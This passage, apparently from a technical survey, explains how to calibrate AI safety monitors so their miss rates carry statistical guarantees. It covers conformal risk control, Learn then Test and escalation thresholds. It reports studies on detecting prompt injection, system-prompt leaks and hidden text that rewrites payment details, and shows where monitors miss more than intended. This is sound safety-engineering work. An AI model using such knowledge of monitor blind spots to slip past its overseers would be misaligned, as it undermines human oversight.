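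The operator also can't tell from the calibration set whether the resulting threshold has a high or low miss rate, because without ties, every set of 100 leads to a threshold with exactly four violations below it. The flagged traffic may even mislead reviewers, since a threshold that misses more violations also produces fewer false alarms and so looks better. In the running example, a set that leads to an 8.9% miss rate produces about 9,000 false alarms a month, while one that leads to a 2.0% miss rate produces about 50,000.

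An unlucky calibration set also affects the miss rate for as long as the threshold stays in use, so its effect doesn't average out over later months. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the error rate in a finite batch of future cases and showed that this distribution doesn't depend on the model or the data. For a month with 1,000 violations, the expected number of misses is about 50, with a standard deviation of 22. If every calibration set led to the same miss rate, the standard deviation would be 7, so most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

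Whether this matters depends on how the operator uses the threshold. A company that calibrates separate monitors for 500 customers, each with its own violations, will have an average miss rate close to the guaranteed one, although some customers will have much higher miss rates than others. The same is true over time for an operator who recalibrates often on fresh violations. If the harm is proportional to the number of misses, the operator may care only about the expected number. But an operator who sets one threshold and leaves it in place for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so the average guarantee doesn't support telling a regulator that this particular monitor misses at most 5% of violations.

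### Calibrating on violations or on all traffic

The n in the rule counts violations only. It is tempting to calibrate on a random sample of all traffic instead, and to count a loss whenever an action is both a violation and cleared. The proof still works, but it now limits a different quantity:

$$P(\text{violation and cleared}) = P(\text{violation}) \times \text{miss rate}.$$

In the running example, 0.1% of actions are violations. With α = 1% and a sample of 10,000 actions, the operator could switch the monitor off and still satisfy the rule, because even if every action is cleared, missed violations make up only 0.1% of all actions.

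To limit the miss rate to 5% this way, the operator would have to set α at 0.005%. The correction 1/(n+1) requires at least 19,999 labelled actions, which would contain about 20 violations. Sampling all traffic therefore doesn't reduce the number of violations needed, and it adds thousands of harmless actions to label. The operator also has to know how common violations are. If they are half as common as the operator believes, the same α permits a miss rate of 10%.

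Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, calibrated a monitor for phone-operating agents on all proposed actions. Their formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. They write that with α = 1%, at most 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful on average, but if the system executes only half of what the agent proposes, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. Neither figure measures the share of harmful actions that the monitor stopped.

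*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the two quantities separately for tool calls in which hidden text might, for instance, replace the account number for a payment. Its main measure is the share of all fields of a given type that an attacker has altered and the monitor lets through. The paper notes that this share depends on how common attacks are, and it also reports the miss rate among attacked fields alone. The two numbers are similar in its benchmarks, where attackers had targeted roughly 85–94% of the fields that determine where an action goes. They would be far apart in ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

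Calibrating on all traffic makes sense for an operator who wants to limit how many violations get through per million actions. If the goal is to limit the miss rate, the calibration set should contain only violations. Schirmer and colleagues do this when they control missed detections, computing the error on the unsafe cases alone.

### Weighting misses by severity

Conformal risk control accepts any loss between 0 and an upper limit, so more harmful misses can count for more. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks gut polyps in medical images, using the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

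For a monitor, the operator can give violation $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so that missing it costs $w_i$. The rule becomes

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i:\,S_i<t} w_i + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

With n = 100 and α = 5%, the weights of the missed violations can total at most 4.05. This allows four missed violations with a weight of 1, or 40 with a weight of 0.1. The added 1 stays the same because the next violation might be of the worst kind, so low weights don't reduce the minimum of 19 violations.

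This limits the average missed severity per violation, but the miss rate for the worst violations can still be high. Suppose 20 of the 100 violations are severe and have a weight of 1, and the other 80 are minor and have a weight of 0.1. If the monitor scores both kinds alike, the rule lets it miss about 14 violations, of which about three are severe. The severe miss rate is then around 14%, nearly three times the limit the operator set. It could reach 25% if all the misses were severe.

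Rahman and colleagues tested this problem on six language models. For fields that determine where an action goes, they aimed to let through at most 1% of altered fields. They tried four ways of setting a single threshold for all types of field, including weighting losses by risk. Each exceeded the limit for at least one model, and the worst let through 21.2%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of field kept the rate between 0.0% and 0.3%, but it also made the agent less useful. The agent's utility score was 9.4–14.9%, compared with up to 43.0% under one of the single thresholds. The comparison used a diagnostic score computed with access to the attacker's text, so a deployed monitor might do worse.

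A monitor usually can't identify severe violations in advance, so it can't apply a separate threshold to them. The operator can instead calibrate one threshold on the severe violations and another on all violations, then use the lower, more cautious one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that using the most cautious setting preserves every average guarantee. In the example above, 20 severe violations are just enough for a 5% target, and their lowest score becomes the threshold for severe violations.

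*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. This is useful when violations vary a lot in severity. It adds nothing when all misses count equally. If 5% of violations get through, the average loss among the worst 10% is 50%, so limiting one figure limits the other. The extension also doesn't turn the average guarantee into a high-confidence one, because it deals with the worst cases, not the worst calibration sets.

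### Training the monitor through the calibration step

Meeting a strict target can produce a great many false alarms. When Yeh and colleagues set the polyp model's threshold to miss only 1% of polyp pixels, the model wrongly flagged as many as 80% of the healthy pixels. Ordinary training optimizes for overall accuracy, without accounting for where calibration will later set the threshold.

Their method, conformal risk training, includes the calibration step in the training. It works as follows:

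1. Split each batch of training examples into two halves.
2. Apply conformal risk control to the first half to find the threshold.
3. Measure false positives at that threshold on the second half, using a smooth approximation so that small changes in a score change the result gradually.
4. Adjust the model to reduce them, allowing for the fact that changing the model also moves the threshold.

Step 4 is fairly easy because the threshold equals the score of one particular polyp pixel, so the two change at the same rate. The model therefore learns to raise the scores of the hard cases that keep the threshold low, and to lower the scores of healthy tissue.

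After training, Yeh and colleagues calibrated the model again on fresh data. The guarantee comes from this calibration and would hold even if the training had made the model worse. They tested false negative targets of 1%, 5% and 10% with ten random splits of the data. The method reduced false positives by 23–42% on average at the same targets. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by calibration also met the targets but still produced many false positives.

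A probe would be a good monitor to try this on, since it is small and takes little compute to retrain. The operator would train it to raise as few false alarms as possible at the threshold set by the miss rate target. But each half-batch used for calibration would need at least 19 violations for a 5% target and 99 for 1%, or its threshold would flag everything. Each training step would also depend heavily on a single low-scoring violation, so a mislabelled example could push the training in the wrong direction. The improvement may also be smaller than it was for polyp images, because each image contains thousands of pixels to learn from, whereas a monitor may get only one score from each violation.

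### Choosing between the two guarantees

Both rules set the threshold at one of the ordered violation scores and differ only in the rank they choose. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that an operator can get the second guarantee by running the average rule with a stricter target. With α = δ = 5%, the stricter target is about 2% for 100 violations and 3.9% for 1,000.

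The table compares the rules in the running example. False alarms are monthly medians over the calibration sets the operator might draw.

| Violations in the calibration set | Average rule: chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% | Average rule: miss rate exceeded by one set in 20 | Average rule: false alarms | High-confidence rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 14.6% | 29,000 | 999,000 (flags everything) |
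| 59 | 43% | 10.3% | 22,000 | 76,000 |
| 100 | 44% | 8.9% | 22,000 | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 6.2% | 20,000 | 27,000 |

With the high-confidence rule, the chance in the second column would be at most 5% in every row. The rule would add about 36,000 false alarms a month at 100 labelled violations and about 7,000 at 1,000. An operator with 1,000 labelled violations therefore has little reason to settle for the average guarantee. An operator with fewer than 59 can get only the average guarantee at these settings, unless they make assumptions about the score distribution.

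Between those sizes, the choice depends on how much harm a bad threshold would do and how soon someone would notice it. If missing 9% of violations for a few weeks would be tolerable and the operator can check the miss rate independently, the average rule is the better choice because it saves a lot of reviewing. If a threshold will stay in place unchecked, or has to support a claim about one monitor, it is worth accepting the extra false alarms.

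The average rule also has an advantage when missed violations are weighted by severity, because it needs no change except the weights. The high-confidence rule's exact binomial calculation doesn't apply to weighted losses, so the operator has to use a looser bound, such as Hoeffding-Bentkus.

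## Choosing among several monitors, prompts or settings

An operator can try many thresholds on one monitor without a statistical correction, because raising the threshold never lowers the miss rate. There is usually no such order among different monitors, differently worded instructions for a language model, or settings such as how long the model reasons before its verdict. If the operator uses the calibration set to choose among these, a guarantee that holds for each candidate on its own can fail for the one chosen.

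### Why the winner is likely to break its guarantee

Suppose an operator has 20 monitors, each as good as the one in the running example, and sets a threshold for each with the umbrella algorithm and the same 100 violations. Each threshold has a 3.7% chance of missing more than 5% of violations. The operator then deploys the monitor with the fewest false alarms. Because the monitors are equally good, this is the one with the highest threshold, which also misses the most violations. If the monitors' scores are independent of each other, the chance that it misses more than 5% is

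$$1-(1-0.037)^{20} \approx 53\%.$$

Choosing among monitors also undermines the guarantee on the average miss rate. Conformal risk control gives each of the 20 monitors an expected miss rate of 4.95%, but the one with the fewest false alarms would typically miss about 9.5% of violations.

Real monitors tend to miss the same violations, so the effect is usually smaller. Operators rarely know how much smaller, and a guarantee has to hold whatever the size of the effect.

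The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the chance that the guarantee fails for at least one can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, however their scores are related. If each chance is at most 0.25%, the total is at most 5%. A candidate that missed none of n violations then passes only if $0.95^n \le 0.0025$, which requires 117 violations instead of 59. A candidate with one miss needs 161 instead of 93. An operator with only 100 violations couldn't certify any of the 20 candidates, even one that caught all 100. With that many violations, the operator could compare at most eight candidates.

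The number of violations needed rises slowly after that, reaching only 194 for 1,000 candidates. With 1,000 violations, choosing among 20 monitors reduces the number of calibration misses allowed from 38 to 31. In the running example, this raises the median number of false alarms from 27,000 to 33,000 a month. Comparing monitors offsets this increase if the best one's average scores for violations and harmless actions are 3.8 standard deviations apart instead of 3.7.

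An operator can avoid the correction by choosing a candidate on one set of violations and certifying it on another. With 117 violations, the operator could use 58 to choose and 59 to certify. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of catching all 59, but only a 31% chance of catching all 117. Splitting therefore works better if 58 violations are enough to find a good candidate, although the Bonferroni correction gives all 20 candidates a chance to pass.

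### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a general method for certifying settings. For a monitor, it works as follows:

1. List N candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, calculate how likely so few misses would be if its true miss rate were exactly α. With m misses among n violations, this p-value is $P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le m)$.
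3. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of certifying any bad setting at or below δ. Under Bonferroni, a setting passes if its p-value is at most δ/N.
4. Deploy any setting that passes, or none if they all fail.

The guarantee covers all the passing settings at once, so the operator can choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms on the same calibration data.

A setting can consist of several numbers, such as thresholds for two monitors, and the operator can limit several error rates at once. To require a miss rate of at most 5% and a false alarm rate of at most 3%, the operator calculates a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. A setting that breaks either limit is then no more likely to pass than if the operator had tested that limit alone, so adding a second limit requires no extra correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to choose two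 thresholds for an image classifier from about a million pairs, with 8,000 calibration images. With δ = 10%, the chosen pair broke a limit in 10% of random splits, the most the guarantee allows.

### Testing in a fixed order

That experiment didn't use Bonferroni, which would have allocated most of δ to settings with no chance of passing. Fixed-sequence testing is more efficient because it uses the full δ for every test. The operator orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, starting with those most likely to pass, and stops testing at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most δ. A setting with no misses therefore again needs only 59 violations, however many other settings are on the list.

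Any order gives a valid guarantee, but one early failure rules out every later setting, so a poor order can exclude settings that would have passed. Settings that differ mainly in strictness have a natural order, from strictest to most lenient. For others, the operator can use separate data to choose an order. The operator can also start from several points in the sequence and divide δ among them.

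Holm's method does not need a preset order. It tests the smallest p-value at δ/N, the next at δ/(N−1), and so on until one fails. The best of 20 candidates still needs at least 117 violations to pass, but once it does, others can pass more easily, giving the operator more to choose from. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used Holm's method to choose among language model checkpoints, prompts and decoding rules. It certified a score that only a small share of a model's outputs would fall below. Across 24 configurations and 11 benchmarks, the certified score was 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni.

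Even an efficient test can need a lot of data. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, set a separate threshold for each of 51 languages on three classification services, so that each service would misclassify at most 5% of the requests it handled by itself. When they simply chose thresholds that met this limit on half the data, the error rate on the other half exceeded 5% about half the time. Fixed-sequence testing could certify a threshold in most cases on only two of the services, and only with 300 or more labels per language.

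### Certifying prompts for monitors without scores

Many language models offered online don't provide the probabilities behind their answers, so the operator has to choose among prompts instead of thresholds. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) used upper confidence bounds to choose prompts. Jawad and colleagues applied the idea to missed attacks with two methods, CPS and CRISP.

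CPS generates all its prompts before using the certification data. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimiser on each. It then calculates the exact Clopper-Pearson bound on each prompt's miss rate, using δ/20, and discards prompts whose bound exceeds α. It chooses the remaining prompt that lets through the most harmless cases.

CPS can't certify a good prompt if the optimiser never wrote one, so CRISP keeps writing prompts during certification. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless cases, and rewrites a promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. The model sees examples only from the training data, but which prompt it rewrites depends on earlier certification results, so information about the certification data can leak into later prompts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and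 Holdout Reuse* (2015) warned that reusing held-out data in this way easily leads to overfitting to that data.

CRISP limits the leak with Guess-and-Check, a method from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). For each new prompt:

1. Guess-and-Check calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data. If this already exceeds α, it rejects the prompt without touching the held-out attacks.
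2. Otherwise, it calculates the same bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, it reports that one, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the training bound is too optimistic, it reports a rounded version of the held-out miss rate plus a safety margin, and counts a failure. When it can no longer round coarsely enough, the search ends.

The proof treats the search as a tree. Given the training data and the random choices of the model that rewrites the prompts, each possible series of answers from Guess-and-Check leads to one particular next prompt. Someone could in principle write out every branch before opening the held-out data, which only determine which branch the search follows. Rounding keeps the number of branches finite, so the method can divide δ among them, much as Bonferroni divides it among a list. After $i$ checks, of which $f$ failed,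 the next check uses a failure probability of

$$\beta = \frac{\delta\, c_i\, c_f}{\nu}, \qquad c_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2 (j+1)^2},$$

where $\nu$ allows for the different orders in which the failures could have occurred and the rounded values they could have revealed. With δ = 10% and no failures, the first check uses 3.7%, the fifth 0.15% and the eleventh 0.03%.

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods with δ = 10% on four datasets. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents and other outside content, while Deepset contains direct attacks in users' messages. The other two contain replies that leak a confidential system prompt or private information. The table shows results on separate test data with GPT-5.4 mini as the monitor. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the share of harmless cases the monitor let through.

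| Dataset | Target miss rate | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% |
| BIPIA | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |
| Deepset | 10% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |
| System prompt leaks | 30% | 21%, 78% | 8%, 60% |
| Private information | 30% | 15%, 97% | 22%, 96% |

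Every certified prompt met its target. On BIPIA, the starting prompt missed 38% of attacks, and a prompt from a standard optimiser that improved only average performance missed 40%. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, CRISP also found a certifiable prompt in all six settings, while CPS found one in five. But with that model and a 10% target on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt let through only 58% of harmless cases, against 84% for CPS.

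The targets in these tests are much looser than the 5% of the running example, and Deepset shows why a stricter target would be hard to meet. CPS had 149 Deepset attacks for certification, so to be certified at the 10% target, a prompt could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. CRISP had only 58 training attacks. After four checks, even a prompt that caught all 58 would have a training bound above 10%, so at most four prompts could reach the held-out data.

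CRISP was also more cautious than necessary. Jawad and colleagues repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits with GPT-4o mini. The guarantee allows a failure in 10% of splits, but none of the certified prompts exceeded its target miss rate on the test data. The average miss rate was 9% with a 20% target and 15% with a 30% target. A less cautious procedure might have let through more harmless cases within the same limits.

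### When a more cautious setting can miss more

Learn then Test gives a high-confidence guarantee. If an operator needs only an average guarantee, conformal risk control is an option for choosing from a list of settings, but its proof assumes that a more cautious setting never misses a violation that a less cautious one caught. Letting a monitor reason for longer may break that assumption, because the extra reasoning could lead it to dismiss a violation it would otherwise have flagged.

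Even when the setting is a threshold, some losses can both rise and fall as it increases. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) removed doubtful claims from AI-written image descriptions and tried to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. Removing a true claim raises that share, so they used Learn then Test, with Hoeffding's inequality, 400 calibration examples and up to 20,000 thresholds. Correcting for so many thresholds loosened their limit from 10% to 17%; with 100 thresholds, it would have been about 14%. They also took the thresholds from the calibration scores, although the standard proof requires a list that doesn't depend on the calibration data.

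Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analysed an example that shows how ordinary conformal risk control fails. Imagine m settings that each miss a share p of violations, independently of one another, followed by a final setting that flags everything. The rule takes the first setting that looks safe on the calibration set. If each bad setting has a probability q of looking safe by luck, the expected miss rate is

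$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^m\big].$$

With 100 violations, α = 5% and p = 10%, q is 2.4%. Twenty such settings give an expected miss rate of 3.8%, which is within the 5% limit, but 100 settings give 9.1%.

In their original work on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed counting a violation as missed at a setting if that setting or any more cautious one misses it. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. Two papers from 2026 propose alternatives.

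*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* bases its guarantee on stability, meaning how little the result depends on any single case. Compare the setting chosen without case $i$, written $\hat t_{-i}$, with the setting $t^*$ that a reference rule would choose from all n+1 cases. The method is β-stable if

$$E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat t_{-i})\right] \le E\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(t^*)\right] + \beta.$$

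If the reference rule keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, the operator's setting keeps it at or below α. For monotone losses, β is zero and the guarantee reduces to ordinary conformal risk control. β is also small when the loss crosses α steeply at a single setting. If the loss comes close to α at two distant settings, a single case can switch the choice from one to the other, and β may be large.

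The operator doesn't know β, so the paper estimates it by resampling the calibration set and lowers the target by that amount. The correction was 0.6 percentage points in an image classification task and less than 0.01 in a task that limited the share of wrongly marked pixels in images of polyps. But the paper doesn't prove that the estimate is high enough, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid this estimate by limiting the operator to a finite list of m settings. For independent cases with losses between 0 and 1, and a final setting whose true risk is within the target, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

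$$D(m,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$. To keep the expected loss at or below α, the operator aims for α − D(m,n) instead, and the final setting must meet this stricter target. They also prove that conformal risk control can't do better than this order in general, although other selection rules might.

The correction is large for a monitor. With 100 settings, it is 5.6 percentage points at 1,000 violations and 1.8 points at 10,000. An operator with a 5% target would need about 1,270 violations for the adjusted target to exceed zero. Learn then Test with Bonferroni has a stronger guarantee and can certify one of 100 settings with 149 violations if that setting has no misses. With 10,000 violations, it accepts an observed miss rate of up to about 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for the finite-list rule. The finite-list rule is stricter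 because its correction, D(m,n), comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when misses are rare.

Which approach is more conservative in practice depends on the task. Learn then Test was more conservative in the experiments on stability. But in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 20 thresholds at δ/20 each, language models kept more of their answers under Learn then Test than under a stability-based method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Learn then Test with the exact binomial test is the better default for an operator who counts every missed violation equally. The average-guarantee methods are more useful for graded losses, particularly when the stability correction is small.

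## Letting the monitor abstain: selective prediction

With a single threshold, the monitor has to clear or flag every case, including those where it can hardly tell a violation from acceptable behavior. Selective prediction lets a classifier leave such cases undecided. A monitor can pass them to a person or a stronger model and decide the rest itself.

### Chow's reject rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should abstain from identifying one. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the machine should abstain whenever its expected loss from answering is at least c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. For a monitor, let p be the probability that a case is a violation. The monitor clears the case if p is below c, treats it as a violation if p is above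 1 − c, and abstains otherwise. With c = 0.2, it abstains when p is from 20% to 80%.

The same reasoning applies when a monitor's two mistakes have different costs, as they usually do. Suppose a human check costs \$5, a missed violation \$10,000 and blocking a harmless action \$20. If an action has probability p of being a violation, clearing it has an expected cost of \$10,000p, which is cheaper than a check when p is below 0.05%. Blocking it has an expected cost of \$20(1 − p), which is cheaper than a check when p is above 75%. In the running example, these probabilities correspond to scores of 1.66 and 4.01. Each month the monitor would block about 377 violations and 30 harmless actions, send about 48,700 actions to reviewers, and clear the rest, including 21 violations.

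Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. Language models often estimate them badly. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo judge which of two answers people would prefer. It was right 72% of the time, but the probabilities it gave its verdicts were off by about 22 percentage points on average, mainly because it was overconfident.

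### Selective risk and coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the costs with a limit on the error rate. They argued that costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot has to decide whether to hand control back to the driver. Their approach uses two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For a monitor that clears cases below a threshold t and escalates all others,

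$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(S < t), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = P(\text{violation} \mid S < t).$$

Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, looks for the highest coverage that keeps selective risk below a target r. It needs scores that rank cases sensibly, but it doesn't need them to be probabilities. For a monitor, it works as follows:

1. Label N cases drawn at random from all traffic, and sort them from least to most suspicious.
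2. Place the threshold in the middle of the list, and count the violations among the cases below it.
3. Calculate the exact binomial upper bound on the selective risk, using a failure probability of δ/⌈log₂N⌉.
4. If the bound is below r, move the threshold halfway up the remaining range to clear more cases. Otherwise, move it halfway down.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ⌈log₂N⌉ tests, then return the last threshold and its bound.

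Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound again, this time on the labelled cases below the threshold. For a fixed threshold, these cases are a random sample of all cases that the monitor would clear, so the number of violations among them is binomial. Dividing δ among the tests is the Bonferroni correction. With 10,000 labelled cases there are 14 tests, so certifying a threshold at a selective risk of 1% with δ = 5% requires at least 561 cleared cases with no violations among them, compared with 299 if the operator tested only one threshold.

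Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used about 25,000 images for calibration, set δ to 0.1%, and aimed for an error rate of 2%. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. ResNet-50 met the target while classifying 59% of the test images, and the older VGG-16 met it while classifying 54%. Researchers still use the algorithm. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), for instance, uses it to decide when to trust a molecule's identification from its mass spectrum.

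One weakness of the proof is that it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on how earlier ones performed on the same labels. This probably does little harm if selective risk rises steadily with the threshold, but selective risk can also fall, because clearing an extra batch of mostly harmless cases dilutes the violations already cleared. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* gives an exact counterexample for a related method whose guarantee holds on average. With 25 calibration examples and a target error rate of 20%, choosing the most permissive threshold that looked safe gave an error rate of 20.8%.

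An operator can avoid this problem with fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest threshold. Jung and colleagues did this for a series of three language models, each of which passed a comparison on when it wasn't confident enough. They wanted the verdicts to agree with human judgement at least 90% of the time, with δ = 10%. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave a verdict on 56% of comparisons. GPT-4-turbo alone, with the most lenient threshold that looked acceptable on the calibration data, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. If the first threshold is so strict that it clears fewer than 299 labelled cases, it can't pass at a 1% target and the test ends there.

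This procedure also clears few cases if confidence doesn't track accuracy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked language models to pick the best of several answers and checked whether raising the confidence threshold raised accuracy. For one large model judging summaries, the higher threshold gave lower accuracy in 14% of pairs of thresholds with five candidates and 34% with twenty. Random confidence scores would give about 50%. Letting the model first narrow the candidates to a shortlist largely eliminated these reversals.

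### A monitor with two thresholds

A monitor can clear cases below a lower threshold $t_1$, block cases at or above an upper threshold $t_2$, and escalate everything in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy of this form is optimal when the score is a true probability and the operator wants to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates and the number of escalations.

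The operator calibrates the lower threshold on violations, because it determines how many of them get through without further review. The upper threshold determines how many harmless cases the monitor blocks without further review, so the operator calibrates it on harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. Certifying with 95% confidence that the monitor blocks no more than 0.1% of harmless cases this way takes at least 2,995 of them, the same minimum as for certifying a 0.1% limit on missed violations.

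Limiting the misses at the lower threshold isn't enough to limit those of the whole system, because the reviewer or stronger model can also clear a violation:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(S < t_1 \mid \text{violation}) + P(t_1 \le S < t_2 \text{ and second stage clears} \mid \text{violation}).$$

The second term can be large. In Anthropic's coding monitor, adding a second check that could overrule blocks more than doubled the miss rate. Cases that confuse a small model also tend to be hard for a better one. In a question-answering test in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration*, a small model answered about two thirds of the questions with an error rate of 8%. The guarantee covered only those answers. A larger model answered the rest, and the overall error rate was 16%, so the larger model got roughly a third of its questions wrong.

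An operator could bound the two terms separately and add the bounds, splitting δ between them. It is more efficient to calibrate the system as a whole, and the umbrella algorithm from Neyman-Pearson classification needs only a small change:

1. Fix $t_2$ and the second stage without using the calibration violations.
2. Send every calibration violation that scores below $t_2$ to the second stage, including those the monitor might clear.
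3. If the second stage clears a violation, replace its score with −∞, since no choice of $t_1$ would catch it.
4. Sort the adjusted scores and use the k-th lowest as $t_1$, with k calculated as before.

This works because raising $t_1$ can only move violations from escalated to cleared, so it still can't reduce the number of misses. With 100 violations and α = δ = 5%, k is 2 and the whole system may miss one calibration violation. If the second stage clears one, $t_1$ has to be the lowest score among the other 99. If it clears two, the calculated threshold is −∞ and the operator can't certify the system, even if it escalates everything.

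Small errors by reviewers can therefore add a lot to their workload. Suppose the monitor in the running example escalates every flagged action and reviewers wrongly clear 2% of the violations they see. To keep the total miss rate at 5%, the monitor itself can miss only 3.1%. Even if the operator knew the score distributions exactly, about 34,000 harmless actions a month would go to reviewers instead of 20,000. If reviewers cleared 5% of violations, lowering the threshold would not be enough to keep the total miss rate at 5%.

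Some monitors already work this way, but their thresholds are tuned on data and come with no guarantee. Kramár and colleagues combined their cyberattack probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they ran only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. Running it on 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text rules check each step of an agent's work, and the 25.8% of steps they leave uncertain go to a language model.

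Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds while the system runs. Each time the strong check gives an answer, the algorithm moves the thresholds to bring the error rates closer to their targets. It also runs the strong check on a random sample of the cases that the weak check would have decided alone, because errors there would otherwise go undetected. The guarantee on error rates holds regardless of which cases arrive or how good the weak check is. On Sudoku puzzles, running the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks per puzzle, and 33.6% were solved without any strong checks.

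For rare violations, though, the guarantee is weak. It allows the miss rate to exceed its target by a margin that includes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n\,q}},$$

where n is the number of violations so far and q is the probability of a random check. After 1,000 violations, with q = 10% and δ = 5%, this term alone is 30 percentage points.

### Why a low selective risk can hide missed violations

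When only one action in 1,000 is a violation, as in the running example, a monitor that flags nothing meets a 1% limit on selective risk. About ten of 10,000 labelled actions would be violations, and if the monitor cleared all 10,000, the upper bound on its selective risk would be 0.22%. The Selection with Guaranteed Risk algorithm would therefore keep raising the threshold until the monitor cleared practically everything.

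*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often a system must abstain. A system that would get a share μ of all cases wrong without abstaining must abstain on at least (μ − r)/(1 − r) of them to reach a selective risk of r. For example, a language model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. If 0.1% of cases are violations, a monitor that clears everything has a μ of 0.1%. With a 1% target, the bound is negative, so the monitor can meet the target without escalating anything.

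Geifman and El-Yaniv left the control of false positive and false negative rates as an open problem. The two kinds of target are related through the frequency of violations. Write π for that frequency, M for the miss rate, F for the false alarm rate and r for selective risk. Violations that the monitor clears make up πM of all cases, and harmless cases that it clears make up (1 − π)(1 − F), so

$$r = \frac{\pi M}{\pi M + (1-\pi)(1-F)}, \qquad M = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{(1-\pi)(1-F)}{\pi}.$$

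The table applies these formulas to a monitor with a false alarm rate of 2%.

| Frequency of violations | Selective risk at a 5% miss rate | Miss rate allowed by a 1% limit on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | any |
| 1% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1% |

An operator could limit the miss rate by choosing a low enough selective risk target, but certifying that target would take many labels. In the running example, a 5% miss rate corresponds to a selective risk of 0.0051%. With δ = 5%, certifying that risk requires about 58,700 labeled cleared actions with no violations among them, although a monitor with exactly this miss rate would let through three violations on average in that many cleared actions. The operator would also have to know π to choose the target.

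The miss rate is the right target for measuring how much protection the monitor provides, while selective risk is the right one for someone who has to rely on the cleared cases, such as a team that filters a dataset and wants to know how many of the remaining items are bad. A low miss rate may not be enough for that team. If half of all cases are violations, a monitor that misses 5% of them and flags half of the harmless cases has a selective risk of 9%.

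### Routing queries to a cheaper language model

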